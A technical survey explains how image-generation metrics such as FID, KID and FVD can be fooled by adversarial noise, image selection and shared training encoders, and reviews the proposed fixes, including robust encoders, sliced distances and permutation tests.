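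Without the multiplier, this is the squared sliced Wasserstein distance, which is also zero only for identical distributions. In the two-dimensional example, projecting the four points onto the first axis gives $-\sqrt5$, 0 and $+\sqrt5$ with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The matching Gaussian has the same mean and variance, so the one-dimensional FID is 0, but the average squared difference after sorting is about 1.09.

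During a training run, MIND with 5,000 images closely tracked FID with 50,000, and computing it from the features took less than a hundredth of the time. The attack reduced MIND to 31.1% of its original value. The researchers also tried a sliced FID, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of each projection, and the attack reduced it to 4.2%.

Those last two percentages can be compared directly because the two measures had the same starting point. Identical copies all have the same value in any projection, and in that case the measures differ only by the multiplier. In one dimension, the sorted distance equals the FID of the two lists plus a remainder for their difference in shape. About 4 of MIND's 31 points therefore came from means and spreads, and the other 27 from shape, which FID ignores.

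How much shape a random projection retains depends on the data. Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections*, show that if there are many features and they depend only weakly on one another, most projections look like bell curves. The squared sliced distance then approaches

$$\frac{1}{d}\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \frac{1}{d}\left(\sqrt{T_r}-\sqrt{T_g}\right)^2,$$

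where $T_r$ and $T_g$ are the total variances of the real and generated features. This formula contains less information than FID, since it ignores how the variance is spread over the directions. The 27 points suggest that Inception features were some way from this extreme in the attack, but a proof that MIND is a true distance does not rule out a similar weakness with another encoder.

### A test against chance

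None of these distances shows by itself whether a difference exceeds what chance would produce. *What FID Hides* addresses this with ZID, short for Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic, which works as follows:

1. It pools the real and generated feature vectors and measures the similarity of every pair in three ways: by rank among nearest neighbours, with a Gaussian kernel of medium width, and with a much narrower one.
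2. For each kind of similarity, it adds up the values within the real set and within the generated set. One number records whether both totals are unusual together, and another records the difference between them.
3. It combines the resulting six numbers into a score, so that a strong signal in any one of them is enough to raise it.
4. It shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" at random, usually 499 times, and recomputes the score each time. The p-value is the share of labellings, counting the original one, that score at least as high as the original.

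Held-out photographs scored 0.86, and about a third of the shuffles did as well or better. The noise images scored 17.2, more than any of the 499 shuffles. The paper treats the resulting p-value of 0.002 as descriptive only, because the optimizer had fitted the noise images to the reference set.

ZID's difference numbers also show the direction of an error, such as too much or too little spread, which FID cannot do. When the author shrank real features by 10% towards their mean, imitating a generator with too little variety, FID improved slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43. ZID labelled such contractions under-dispersed. In a test of the image generator DiT-XL/2, ZID identified too much spread at the weakest guidance setting and too little at the stronger ones, for all six categories. FID, averaged over the categories, got worse on both sides of its best setting, so it did not distinguish the two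 errors.

The same paper compares several statistics on real CIFAR-10 features that its author distorted in eight ways, at six levels of severity. Four of the distortions leave the mean and covariance unchanged. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the score always rises with severity. The MMD correlations are for a version that sums kernels of several widths.

| Statistic | Zero in theory when the two distributions have | Share left after the attack with 4,096 copies | Correlation with severity, mean | Correlation with severity, worst distortion |
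|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | equal means and covariances | 11.2% | 0.27 | −0.41 |
| KID | equal moments up to order three | not tested | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | no difference at all | 12.2% | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| MIND | no difference at all | 31.1% | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| ZID | no fixed zero point; the score depends on the sample | not tested | 0.83 | 0.56 |

ZID clearly performs best, but its own author designed the tests. The sets held only 200 images, far fewer than the 5,000 recommended for MIND. A significant p-value also gives little information about quality, because current generators differ detectably from real data. For DiT-XL/2, the test rejected equality at every guidance setting, including the best.

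A more basic limitation is that the attacks used to test both MIND and ZID targeted means and covariances. The results therefore show how well the new statistics withstand an attack on FID, but not how well they withstand a direct attack. Nadjahi and colleagues list several generators that other researchers trained on sliced Wasserstein distances, so it is certainly possible to optimize for such a score.

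### What no statistic can restore

All these repairs start from the feature vectors, so they inherit whatever the encoder discarded. Bińkowski and colleagues note that KID is equivalent to an MMD computed directly on images, with the kernel

$$K(a,b) = k(\phi(a), \phi(b)),$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder and $a$ and $b$ are images. Images with the same features are interchangeable in this formula, so even a kernel that separates all distributions of features can't separate all distributions of images. The same goes for sorting and shuffling.

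A human study by Jayasumana and colleagues fits this argument. They compared the full version of Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its pictures in steps, with a version they stopped early to make its pictures worse. Over 1,633 prompts, raters preferred the full version 92.5% of the time and the shortened one 6.9%. Yet the shortened version had the better FID, at 18.42 against 21.40, and the better KID, at 0.0080 against 0.0105. Replacing FID's statistic with KID's therefore did not help, whereas the researchers' own metric, which also changes the encoder, ranked the two versions as the raters did. The comparison doesn't prove that Inception features lacked the necessary information, since KID goes only one order beyond FID and a finer statistic might have found it.

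Changes that the encoder registers but people cannot see cause the reverse problem. In the attack with 4,096 copies of one picture, the features of the copies spread out towards those of the real data, so even a perfect measure of distance in feature space should have improved. A finer statistic forces the attacker to match more of the feature distribution, but an optimizer that can adjust each image's features separately can do that too. It can even give noise images the features of individual real photographs.

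## Matching the features themselves

Giving each fake the features of a different real photograph defeats FID, KID, MIND and ZID. If the match is exact and the photographs are a sample the evaluator has never used, the fakes must score the same as real photographs would.

An approximate match is nearly as good. If $n$ fakes have features $f(x_i)$ and the photographs they imitate have features $f(r_i)$, the FID between the two sets obeys

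$$\mathrm{FID} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|f(x_i) - f(r_i)\|^2.$$

FID is the least average squared movement needed to turn one Gaussian into the other, which never exceeds the least needed to turn one set of features into the other. Moving every fake to its partner is one way to turn one set into the other, so FID is at most the average squared distance between partners. Suppose the photographs have a single feature at 0, 2 and 4, and the fakes have it at 0.1, 2.1 and 4.1. FID and the average squared distance are then both 0.01. If some fakes are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel and FID is lower still.

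By similar reasoning, MIND is at most about three times the average squared error, and the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ is at most that error divided by $\sigma^2$. Fakes that imitate photographs in the reference set can still be detected, because each has a suspiciously close neighbour there. An attacker can avoid detection this way by imitating photographs outside the set.

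### Noise with the features of photographs

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) carried out the attack in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*. For each photograph, they started from random pixels and adjusted them over 100 gradient steps to bring their Inception features closer to the photograph's. The resulting images still look like noise, but their FID was 1.05 for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels and 9.94 for CIFAR-10 at 32 by 32.

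The noise's score of 1.05 is lower than the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues measured for real validation images, but the comparison is biased in the noise's favor. Alfarra and colleagues scored the noise against the same photographs it imitated, so exact copies would have scored 0, whereas validation images are scored against training images, which are different photographs. Even so, a score within about 1 of perfect is remarkable for images that show nothing.

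Such images exist because Inception-v3 reduces the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image to 2,048. Around a typical image, there are therefore at least 148,480 independent directions in which a very small change to the pixels leaves the features unchanged. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, so only 1,024 such directions are guaranteed, which probably explains the worse match.

The older Inception Score was even easier to raise, since it uses no real images. Alfarra and colleagues picked a random category for each noise image and adjusted the pixels until Inception-v3 assigned the image to that category. On CIFAR-10, the adjusted noise scored 94.87, compared with 11.54 for the real photographs. On ImageNet, it scored 136.82, about half the real images' score of 250.74.

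They also ran the attack in reverse. Starting from real photographs, they pushed the features as far as possible from their original values while changing no pixel by more than 1% of the brightness range. People can't tell the altered photographs from the originals, yet the FID between the two sets was 7,929 on ImageNet and 473 on CIFAR-10.

These results show opposite faults in the metric. With the noise images, it misses differences that people see. With the altered photographs, it reacts to changes in the perceptual null space, which people don't notice. An FID of 7,929 is useless to a developer who wants a better score, but the same sensitivity can also lower FID, which counts as an improvement, as it did in the attack with 4,096 copies of one picture.

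### Model metamers

Vision scientists study blind spots of this kind using metamers, which are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at some stage of a network.

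They made metamers much as Alfarra and colleagues made their noise images, by starting from noise and following the gradient. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of two random images match each other, and if the network put it in the same category as the original. People then sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

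For ten standard image classifiers, recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones. FID uses features from a similarly late stage. Results were similar for four networks that learned without labels, a type of encoder researchers often propose as a replacement for Inception-v3. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape, didn't help. The problem also occurs outside vision, since metamers from the late stages of two speech networks sounded like noise to listeners.

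Other networks also generally failed to recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers. Across 219 stages of image networks, people and other networks largely recognized the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, which supports checking a score with a second encoder.

It also suggests that an attacker who has to satisfy several encoders may end up producing an image of the real object. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. It matched several networks in turn, switching every few steps, and with a suitable procedure the late-stage metamers looked natural and were recognizable.

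Images other than noise can also share a photograph's features. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients for images that a network treats as alike. For the late stages of standard networks, other networks recognized these images far more often than they recognized metamers, even though the images were further from the original. An image generator trained on photographs starts among natural-looking pictures and may never come near the noise. Metamers therefore show that a blind spot exists, but not that ordinary development will lead a generator into it.

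### A robustly trained encoder

Alfarra and colleagues proposed keeping FID's formula but replacing its encoder. They trained a new Inception network adversarially. At each step, a search finds the small pixel change that most disturbs the classification, and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly. They call the resulting score R-FID. The table gives its values for ImageNet photographs, using the more robust of their two encoders. Noise strength is the standard deviation of the random noise as a share of the brightness range.

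| Images compared with the original photographs | R-FID |
|---|---|
| Attack, pixels changed by at most 1% | 4.5 |
| Attack, at most 2% | 92.1 |
| Attack, at most 3% | 264.6 |
| Attack, at most 8% | 960.7 |
| Random noise, strength 10% | 16.65 |
| Random noise, strength 40% | 198.3 |
| Mildest blur tested | 15.54 |
| Strongest blur tested | 89.11 |
| Noise images optimized to match the features | 340 |

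Raw distances from different encoders are on different scales, so the drop from 7,929 to 4.5 for the 1% attack is not a direct measure of improvement. It is fairer to compare the attack with the blurred and noisy photographs, which the same encoder scored. The 1% attack raises the score less than the mildest visible damage does, as it should. At 3%, however, the attack raises the score more than random noise over ten times as strong. Robust training has made the null space much smaller but has not removed it.

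The optimized noise images scored 340, worse than any of the blurred or noisy photographs. This is encouraging, but it shows only that 100 steps of optimization did not find a good match. One could still exist, because an encoder that reduces an image to a couple of thousand numbers has to give many images the same features, however its developers trained it.

Feather and colleagues provide some evidence of what a more successful search would find. Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable to people in every image network they tested, though those from late stages of the networks never became as recognizable as photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not make metamers more recognizable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between a network's robustness and how recognizable its metamers were was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

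This makes sense because the two faults are logically separate. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore invisible changes, which directly targets the null space, but it doesn't require the network to respond to visible ones. Feather and colleagues found two networks that resisted adversarial attacks equally well. One was modified to shrink its internal maps without jagged artefacts, and the other had a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. The first network's metamers were much more recognizable.

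It is unclear whether R-FID is better for grading ordinary generators. StyleGAN2's portraits scored 113.8, compared with 0.006 between two halves of the real portraits, and Alfarra and colleagues take this as a sign that R-FID separates generated images from real ones more clearly. But photographs with random noise of 20% strength scored only 61.33 with the same encoder. Although the two scores come from different datasets, few viewers would find StyleGAN2's portraits less realistic than the noisy photographs.

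Their argument that FID fails to reward quality is also weaker than it seems, because FID is supposed to penalize a loss of variety. They point out that FID worsened from 2.65 to 21.81 when they used truncation, a StyleGAN2 setting that yields cleaner but more uniform portraits. R-FID was also better for the more varied set, at 113.8 against 119.9 with truncation.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) provides better support for robust encoders. It reports that adversarial fine-tuning brought CLIP's and DINO's similarity scores closer to human judgements, even on unattacked images. Those tests compare individual images, so they evaluate the encoder directly but Fréchet distances only indirectly.

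### One noise pattern for every image

Editing each image separately is very different from anything a generator does. Gao and colleagues added the same noise pattern to every image, which left the attacker much less freedom but still closed almost half the gap between the generator's FID and that of real validation images.

Because all the images share the pattern, it can't give any of them the features of a particular photograph and has to shift the features of the whole set in a useful way. One possible explanation is that the generator's images lack some fine texture and the noise triggers the features that this texture would have triggered. This resembles the JPEG compression of the church pictures, except that the damage is now easy to see. A generator could also plausibly learn to add one fixed pattern by itself, and Gao and colleagues observed related artefacts when they trained generators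 on the score.

### Seat belts in portraits

Attacks on pixels don't show whether FID can mislead when the images are unaltered. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues began by asking which parts of an image affect the score. FID can't be computed for a single image, so they computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images in advance and added one more. They then calculated how sensitive FID was to each value in that image's last feature maps. They weighted the maps by their influence on FID and summed them to produce a heatmap to lay over the image.

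In portraits, the hot areas coincided with the region for the image's most likely ImageNet category, even though the calculation doesn't use the category. ImageNet has no category for faces, so Inception-v3 assigns portraits to poorly fitting categories such as "seat belt", "mortarboard" or "oboe", which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call fringe classes. Pictures of cats fared better because ImageNet has several cat categories, though background objects such as washbasins still had some influence.

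In a check of the heatmaps, adding noise to the more important half of each picture's pixels raised FID more than adding it to the less important half, as expected if FID has a blind spot for faces. The heatmaps also suggest that the null space can be exploited by matching the fringe classes of the real portraits and leaving the faces as they are.

### Choosing 50,000 images from 250,000

The simplest version of this idea matches only the number of images in each category. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recorded how many of 50,000 real images Inception-v3 assigned to each category. They then drew generated images one by one and discarded any whose category had already reached its count. This lowered FID by between 8% and 11% on five datasets. For portraits, FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, while the distance on CLIP features fell by only 0.7%.

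A stronger version selects images by all 2,048 features:

1. StyleGAN2 generates 250,000 candidate images, and Inception-v3 computes their features once.
2. Each candidate gets a weight, and all the weights start out equal.
3. The optimizer computes the weighted mean and covariance of the candidates' features and puts them into the FID formula.
4. It calculates how FID would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts all the weights to lower it.
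5. After about 100,000 rounds of steps 3 and 4, which take some 48 hours on one graphics processor, the weights become probabilities for drawing the final 50,000 images. The same image may come up more than once.

In the one-feature example, suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the candidates have the values −2, 0, 0 and 2. With equal weights, the candidates have mean 0 and standard deviation about 1.41, so FID is $(2 - 1.41)^2$, or about 0.35. If the optimizer puts half the weight on −2 and half on 2, FID drops to 0, even though the candidates themselves are unchanged and the weighted set no longer includes the value 0.

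The table gives the results for the five datasets. SwAV is an encoder trained without labels. The last three columns show how much the Fréchet distance fell for the same selection when measured with other encoders.

| Images | FID, random choice | FID, selected | Change in FID | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63.0% | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
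| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −62.7% | −33.1% | −10.0% | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| Dogs (25,000 candidates) | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

The selection changed neither the generator nor the individual images, but it could still have improved the set by removing failures. To check this, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared the tenth of the candidates with the largest weights to the tenth with the smallest. Both groups contained realistic pictures and obvious failures in roughly equal proportions. The researchers judged the pictures themselves and ran no rating study, so a slight improvement is possible and would fit the small drops under CLIP and SwAV. An improvement large enough to match the two-thirds cut in FID should have been obvious.

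Most of the FID gain seems to depend on how ImageNet classifiers sort portraits, including the labels for things that aren't there. The selection could also have improved something real that nobody notices in single pictures, since FID is meant to compare whole sets and a set with the right share of bow ties is closer to the training data than one with too few. But a caption-trained encoder such as CLIP should also register bow ties and seat belts, and the distance measured with CLIP fell by only 4.3% for portraits. The distance measured with ResNet-50, which learned the same ImageNet categories as Inception-v3, showed much more of the gain.

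Selecting images by their category scores, which the network computes one linear step later, was nearly as effective and lowered the FID for portraits to 2.22. Selection still helped when it used only a list of each image's $N$ most likely categories, without the scores. As $N$ grew from 1, FID fell quickly while the CLIP distance for portraits hardly changed. Using categories from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

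The selection also lowered the kernel distances, although the optimizer never used them. KID fell by 87% to 96% across the five datasets, and a version with a Gaussian kernel fell by about as much. These drops are larger than FID's partly because FID keeps its small-sample bias, whereas KID can fall to zero. The drop in the kernel distances is the clearest evidence that the weakness lies in the features. The selected images were closer to the real ones in the feature space by every statistic tried, but they looked no better or worse to a viewer.

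Selection is weaker than an attack on pixels but more relevant to ordinary practice, because a generator that happened to reproduce the fringe classes more faithfully would gain the same advantage without any selection. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect this happened with the generator Projected FastGAN.

### Frozen videos

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, repeated the selection experiment with video. The Fréchet video distance (FVD) normally uses I3D, an action-recognition network. The objects in a video are often enough to identify the action. A network can recognize "playing saxophone", for instance, by finding a saxophone, even if the musician doesn't move.

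They first tested how much FVD responds to flicker. They warped real videos either by distorting all the frames of a clip identically or by distorting each frame differently, which causes heavy flicker. Both methods damaged individual frames about equally, with FID differing by at most about 1%. Averaged over warping and motion blur, the other distortion they used, the flicker raised FVD by 14% to 18% on four datasets, by 36% on time-lapse films of the sky and by only 4% on videos of faces. With features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, the increase from uneven warping was about five times as large.

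Lee and Kim later split these distances into contributions from separate directions of the feature space. With I3D, the directions associated with appearance accounted for more of the distance between flickering and real videos than those associated with flicker, while the reverse was true with VideoMAE-v2. So I3D's features do reflect flicker, but too weakly to add much to the total distance.

For the selection experiment, Ge and colleagues needed videos whose motion could not improve, so they generated 16,384 clips per model and replaced each with its first frame repeated 16 times. They then optimized weights, separately for each encoder, to pick 2,048 of these frozen clips. The table shows four of their ten combinations of generator and dataset.

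| Generator and dataset | Encoder | Moving clips | Frozen clips, random choice | Frozen clips, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGAN, sky | I3D | 157.13 | 230.64 | 115.55 |
| | VideoMAE-v2 | 174.79 | 408.17 | 362.84 |
| TATS, sky | I3D | 125.62 | 279.75 | 126.32 |
| | VideoMAE-v2 | 213.33 | 375.74 | 353.15 |
| PVDM, human actions | I3D | 348.81 | 1,135.61 | 605.09 |
| | VideoMAE-v2 | 369.14 | 1,032.90 | 898.48 |
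| StyleGAN-V, faces | I3D | 56.22 | 353.79 | 242.04 |
| | VideoMAE-v2 | 194.68 | 547.24 | 520.98 |

Freezing the clips always made FVD worse, so the metric does respond to missing motion. Selecting among the frozen clips then reversed much of that increase, lowering FVD by 32% to 55% across the ten combinations. For the sky videos, selected frozen clips from DIGAN scored better than the same generator's moving clips. When FVD was computed with VideoMAE-v2 features, selection lowered it by only 5% to 13%.

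For motion, this is a pure null-space effect, because every clip was motionless before and after the selection. This is less certain for the content of the frames. When Ge and colleagues selected among ordinary moving clips, those with the smallest weights looked clearly worse, so selection did remove some failures. They attribute the difference from the portrait experiment to video generators being less consistent. Better first frames may likewise explain some of the gain with frozen clips, but probably not most of it, because the reductions under VideoMAE-v2 were small.

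The same weakness affected comparisons in which nobody had tried to lower the score. StyleGAN-V normally produces natural motion in long videos of the sky, but a variant with a different motion module falls into repeating patterns. On 128-frame clips, the variant still scored better than the original on the standard metric, FVD with I3D features, at 172.71 against 190.82 (lower is better). With VideoMAE-v2 features, the original scored better, at 332.80 against 616.74.

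## Using the grader's network, or a relative of it, in training

The selection experiments optimized the score directly, as did Yang and colleagues when they trained generators on Fréchet distances. But a generator can gain the same kind of advantage even if nobody optimizes the score, if its developers train it with a network that resembles the grader's. Researchers in machine translation call a similar problem metric interference. A shared encoder is a network that is used, either itself or through a close relative, both to build a system and to grade it. A relative is enough because networks that learned the same task respond to many of the same things, as Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 did in the selection experiments.

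Pretrained encoders help too much for developers to just avoid them. Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, trained an ImageNet generator with and without one, and the best encoder cut its FID from 134.56 to 3.46. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, could not get their method to work on ImageNet without an encoder. Much of this benefit is real improvement in the images, so it is hard to tell how much of a good score comes from sharing a network with the grader.

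### How the grader's features reach the generator

One way to use the grader's network, or a relative of it, in training is through the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. If the discriminator works on the features of a frozen ImageNet classifier, it can detect only differences that appear in those features, so training removes only those differences.

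A feature-matching loss pulls the features of generated images towards those of real ones, without using a discriminator. The encoder in such a loss may be distilled from another network, meaning that it was trained to reproduce that network's outputs. It then responds to and ignores many of the same things as the original.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect two less direct routes, though they tested neither. Developers sometimes use an ImageNet classifier to choose photographs for the training set, or to tune how images are drawn from a finished generator. Choosing photographs this way would give the generator a training set that already suits the classifier's features.

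A simple case shows why the grader never has to appear in training. Suppose the grader's features $\phi(x)$ are a linear function of the training encoder's features $f(x)$, so that $\phi(x) = A f(x)$ for some matrix $A$. Then their means and covariances obey

$$\mu_\phi = A\mu_f \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Sigma_\phi = A\,\Sigma_f A^\top.$$

A generator that matches the real mean and covariance under $f$ therefore has an FID of 0. If $A$ stretches no distance more than $s$-fold, FID is at most $s^2$ times the Fréchet distance under $f$, so reducing that distance lowers this upper bound. With one feature and $A = 3$, for example, a Fréchet distance of 2 under $f$ gives an FID of 18, and halving that distance halves the FID.

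Linear maps from real encoders predict only part of the variance in the grader's features. Van Assel and colleagues fitted such maps on 2,048 ImageNet images and tested them on unseen images. The map from a network they had trained to imitate Inception-v3 predicted 46% of the variance in the real Inception features. Maps from networks that had mainly learned to fill in hidden parts of images predicted 9% to 12%.

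### Projected FastGAN

The discriminator of Projected FastGAN, a 2021 generator, works on features from EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier. Pretrained discriminators like this one make training much faster and lower FID considerably. But when Axel Sauer and colleagues, who introduced the method, ran a human preference study, they found Projected FastGAN's portraits lower in quality and less varied than StyleGAN2's.

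Kynkäänniemi and colleagues followed this up by training a Projected FastGAN on portraits and comparing it with StyleGAN2 at roughly equal FID and similar recall, a measure of variety that counts how many real images have a generated image close by in a feature space. In uncurated samples, Projected FastGAN's faces were much more distorted than StyleGAN2's. Consistent with the human study, the Fréchet distance on CLIP features was about 40% lower for StyleGAN2.

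They explain this as an accidental leak. The discriminator responds to fringe classes such as seat belts, so the generator learns to reproduce these more faithfully than matters to viewers, and its FID improves, as it did in the selection experiments.

However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the leak, because the two systems also have different generators. FID has a blind spot for faces, so a generator that drew good backgrounds and poor faces could get a misleadingly good score even without a leak. A cleaner test would keep the generator the same and change only what the training encoder has learned.

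### Class labels in drifting models

Deng and colleagues ran a test of this kind in February 2026. Their "drifting" method trains a generator that produces an image in a single pass. At each step, the loss pulls each generated image's features towards those of similar real images and pushes them away from those of other generated images. The pull and the push cancel once the distributions of generated and real images match.

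The encoder first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, without labels. For their best results, the researchers then trained it for another 3,000 steps in which it also learned the ImageNet categories, the same ones that Inception-v3 learned. They acknowledge that such features may interact with FID, so they also trained the generator with the encoder as it was before those steps:

| Training length (epochs) | FID, encoder with label training | FID, encoder without | Difference |
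|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1.96 | 2.31 | 0.35 |
| 640 | 1.68 | 2.02 | 0.34 |
| 1,280 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 0.18 |

Most of the result clearly doesn't depend on labels. The last 0.18 may be gaming, but labels might also help the generator draw better objects. Scoring both versions with an unrelated encoder would help to decide. Deng and colleagues report a distance on DINOv2 features for only one version, at two guidance settings. It was 143.4 at the setting with the best FID and 96.5 at a stronger one. A rival one-step generator, DMF-XL/2, scored 122.3, so which of the two is ahead depends on the setting.

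Measurements by Yang and colleagues give more reason for doubt. The team compared many generators with the same code, including a version of the drifting model that works directly on pixels and pMF-L, another one-step pixel generator of similar size. The drifting model had a much better FID (1.43 against 2.72) but a worse FDr6 (10.51 against 9.09). It did worse on FDr6 despite the advantage of being trained with a ConvNeXt-v2 encoder, one of the six networks behind that metric.

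Guidance may explain part of this reversal. Stronger guidance improved the drifting model's DINOv2 distance by about a third, and if it improved the model's FDr6 as much, the model would overtake pMF-L. In that case, the guidance setting that is best for FID would be a poor one for the other encoders, and the low FID would still overstate how close the images are to real ones.

### An encoder that imitates Inception-v3

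In June 2026, Van Assel and colleagues tried training with networks closer to the grader's. Their one-step generator also trains on a feature-matching loss. For each category, the loss pairs the features of 64 generated images with those of 128 real ones to keep the total squared distance small, then moves each generated image towards its partners. They compared five encoders of identical design. One had learned to imitate Inception-v3, and another to imitate DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. The other three had learned to fill in images with 50%, 60% or 75% of the content hidden, and were then trained briefly on labels, like the drifting encoder.

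In the table, coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby, and higher is better. For the distances, lower is better.

| Training encoder | FID | Distance, CLIP | Distance, DINOv2 | Coverage, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134.56 | 195.85 | 1,657.73 | 0.01 |
| Imitates Inception-v3 | 4.88 | 78.19 | 409.50 | 0.37 |
| Imitates DINOv3 | 3.60 | 17.07 | 78.25 | 0.84 |
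| Fills in images, 75% hidden | 6.66 | 25.87 | 138.69 | 0.77 |
| Fills in images, 60% hidden | 3.84 | 40.84 | 221.87 | 0.65 |
| Fills in images, 50% hidden | 3.46 | 31.02 | 189.38 | 0.72 |

The generator trained with the Inception imitator came fourth of five on FID, ahead of the one whose encoder had learned with 75% of its input hidden. But its CLIP distance was three times as large as that generator's, and the researchers judged that its samples looked substantially worse. They call this metric hacking. They also computed six measures of distance, fidelity and variety with CLIP features and six with DINOv2 features, and this generator came last on eleven of the twelve. The exception was density under DINOv2, which is higher when generated images lie where real ones are crowded. The generator trained without an encoder scored eight times higher on density even though it had collapsed to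 a few kinds of image, so a better density score is not good evidence of a better generator.

Training on an imitation of the grader's features did not give the best FID. Van Assel and colleagues explain this by splitting the evaluation error into the training loss, the mismatch between the two encoders, and the error from matching small batches instead of whole distributions. Imitating Inception-v3 reduces the mismatch but increases the batch error. To measure the batch error, they drew two random sets of 128 real images and compared where matching to each set would move the same generated images. The normalized disagreement was 0.240 with the Inception imitator and at most 0.170 with the encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Even with the imitator as grader, the generator trained on it scored worse (0.17) than the one trained on the fill-in encoder with 50% of the image hidden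 (0.08).

So the imitator was a poor encoder to train with, and FID understated how poor. It is hard to say by how much, because FID also misranked the generator trained with 75% hidden, which came last on FID but second on the CLIP distance. A more telling comparison bypasses these encoders and uses the compressed images that all the generators produce, which a decoder then turns into pixels. On the compressed images, the generator trained with the Inception imitator was at a distance of 510 from the real data, far worse than the 180 of the generator trained with no encoder. Its images apparently differed greatly from real ones in properties that Inception's features barely register, which added little to its FID.

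### A test that found no leakage

Zheng and Yang (2025), in *Revisiting Diffusion Models*, used the same type of discriminator as Projected FastGAN and came to the opposite conclusion. They started from EDM, a diffusion model that produces an image by removing noise in many steps. They turned it into a one-step generator by training it against a discriminator that works on the features of two ImageNet classifiers. Their best version keeps about 85% of the original parameters frozen and needs 5 to 10 million training images, while comparable methods use hundreds of millions. They argue that EDM already had the ability to generate in one step and that the short GAN training only unlocked it.

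They also computed a Fréchet distance on CLIP features, because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had warned of leaks. The table compares their generator with SiD, a one-step method without this kind of discriminator.

| Images | FID, SiD | FID, Zheng and Yang | Change | CLIP distance, SiD | CLIP distance, Zheng and Yang | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.52 | 1.13 | −26% | 0.75 | 0.51 | −32% |
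| Animal faces | 1.62 | 1.24 | −23% | 0.32 | 0.18 | −44% |
| Portraits | 1.55 | 0.83 | −46% | 0.80 | 0.81 | +1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.92 | 1.56 | −19% | 0.65 | 0.66 | +2% |

Zheng and Yang conclude that their results do not come from leakage. The table supports this for ImageNet and the animal faces, where the CLIP distance fell by even more than FID did. For portraits, however, FID nearly halved while the CLIP distance stayed the same, which is the pattern a leak would produce. Portraits are also the kind of image that exposed Projected FastGAN. ImageNet has no category for human faces, which may explain the difference. CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this explanation well, because most of its ten categories have counterparts in ImageNet.

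The comparison with EDM is also mixed. On portraits, the new generator improved on EDM under both encoders, with FID falling from 2.39 to 0.83 and the CLIP distance from 1.18 to 0.81, so at least some of that gain seems real. On CIFAR-10, FID improved from 1.98 to 1.56, but the CLIP distance worsened from 0.53 to 0.66.

Zheng and Yang's method of choosing a discriminator could have encouraged a leak. They tried five on CIFAR-10 and kept the one with the best FID. Training collapsed with the two that were not built on an ImageNet classifier, which again shows how useful pretrained features are. They chose among the other three by FID alone, which favors a discriminator that leaks more.

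### Generators trained with DINOv2

REPA, a training method from 2024, adds a term to a diffusion model's loss that pulls its internal features towards those that a frozen encoder, typically DINOv2, computes for the clean image. REPA-E extends this to the network that compresses the images. RAE, the generator from *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, goes furthest, since it generates the encoder's features themselves and leaves it to a decoder to turn them into an image. These generators are a hard case because their scores are good on several encoders at once, as the figures from Yang and colleagues show:

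| Generator | Role of the pretrained encoder | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | none | 2.12 | 8.44 |
| SiT with REPA | target for internal features | 1.42 | 5.45 |
| REPA-E | target for internal features and for the compression network | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| RAE | supplies the features that the model generates | 1.16 | 3.26 |
| Drifting model (compressed images) | feature-matching loss | 1.53 | 10.92 |

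The most useful comparison is between SiT with and without REPA, since the network is the same size in both. With REPA, FID is 33% lower and FDr6 is 35% lower. The drifting model, by contrast, has a better FID than plain SiT but a worse FDr6. Some of REPA's gain may come from guidance, which the REPA version applies during only part of generation.

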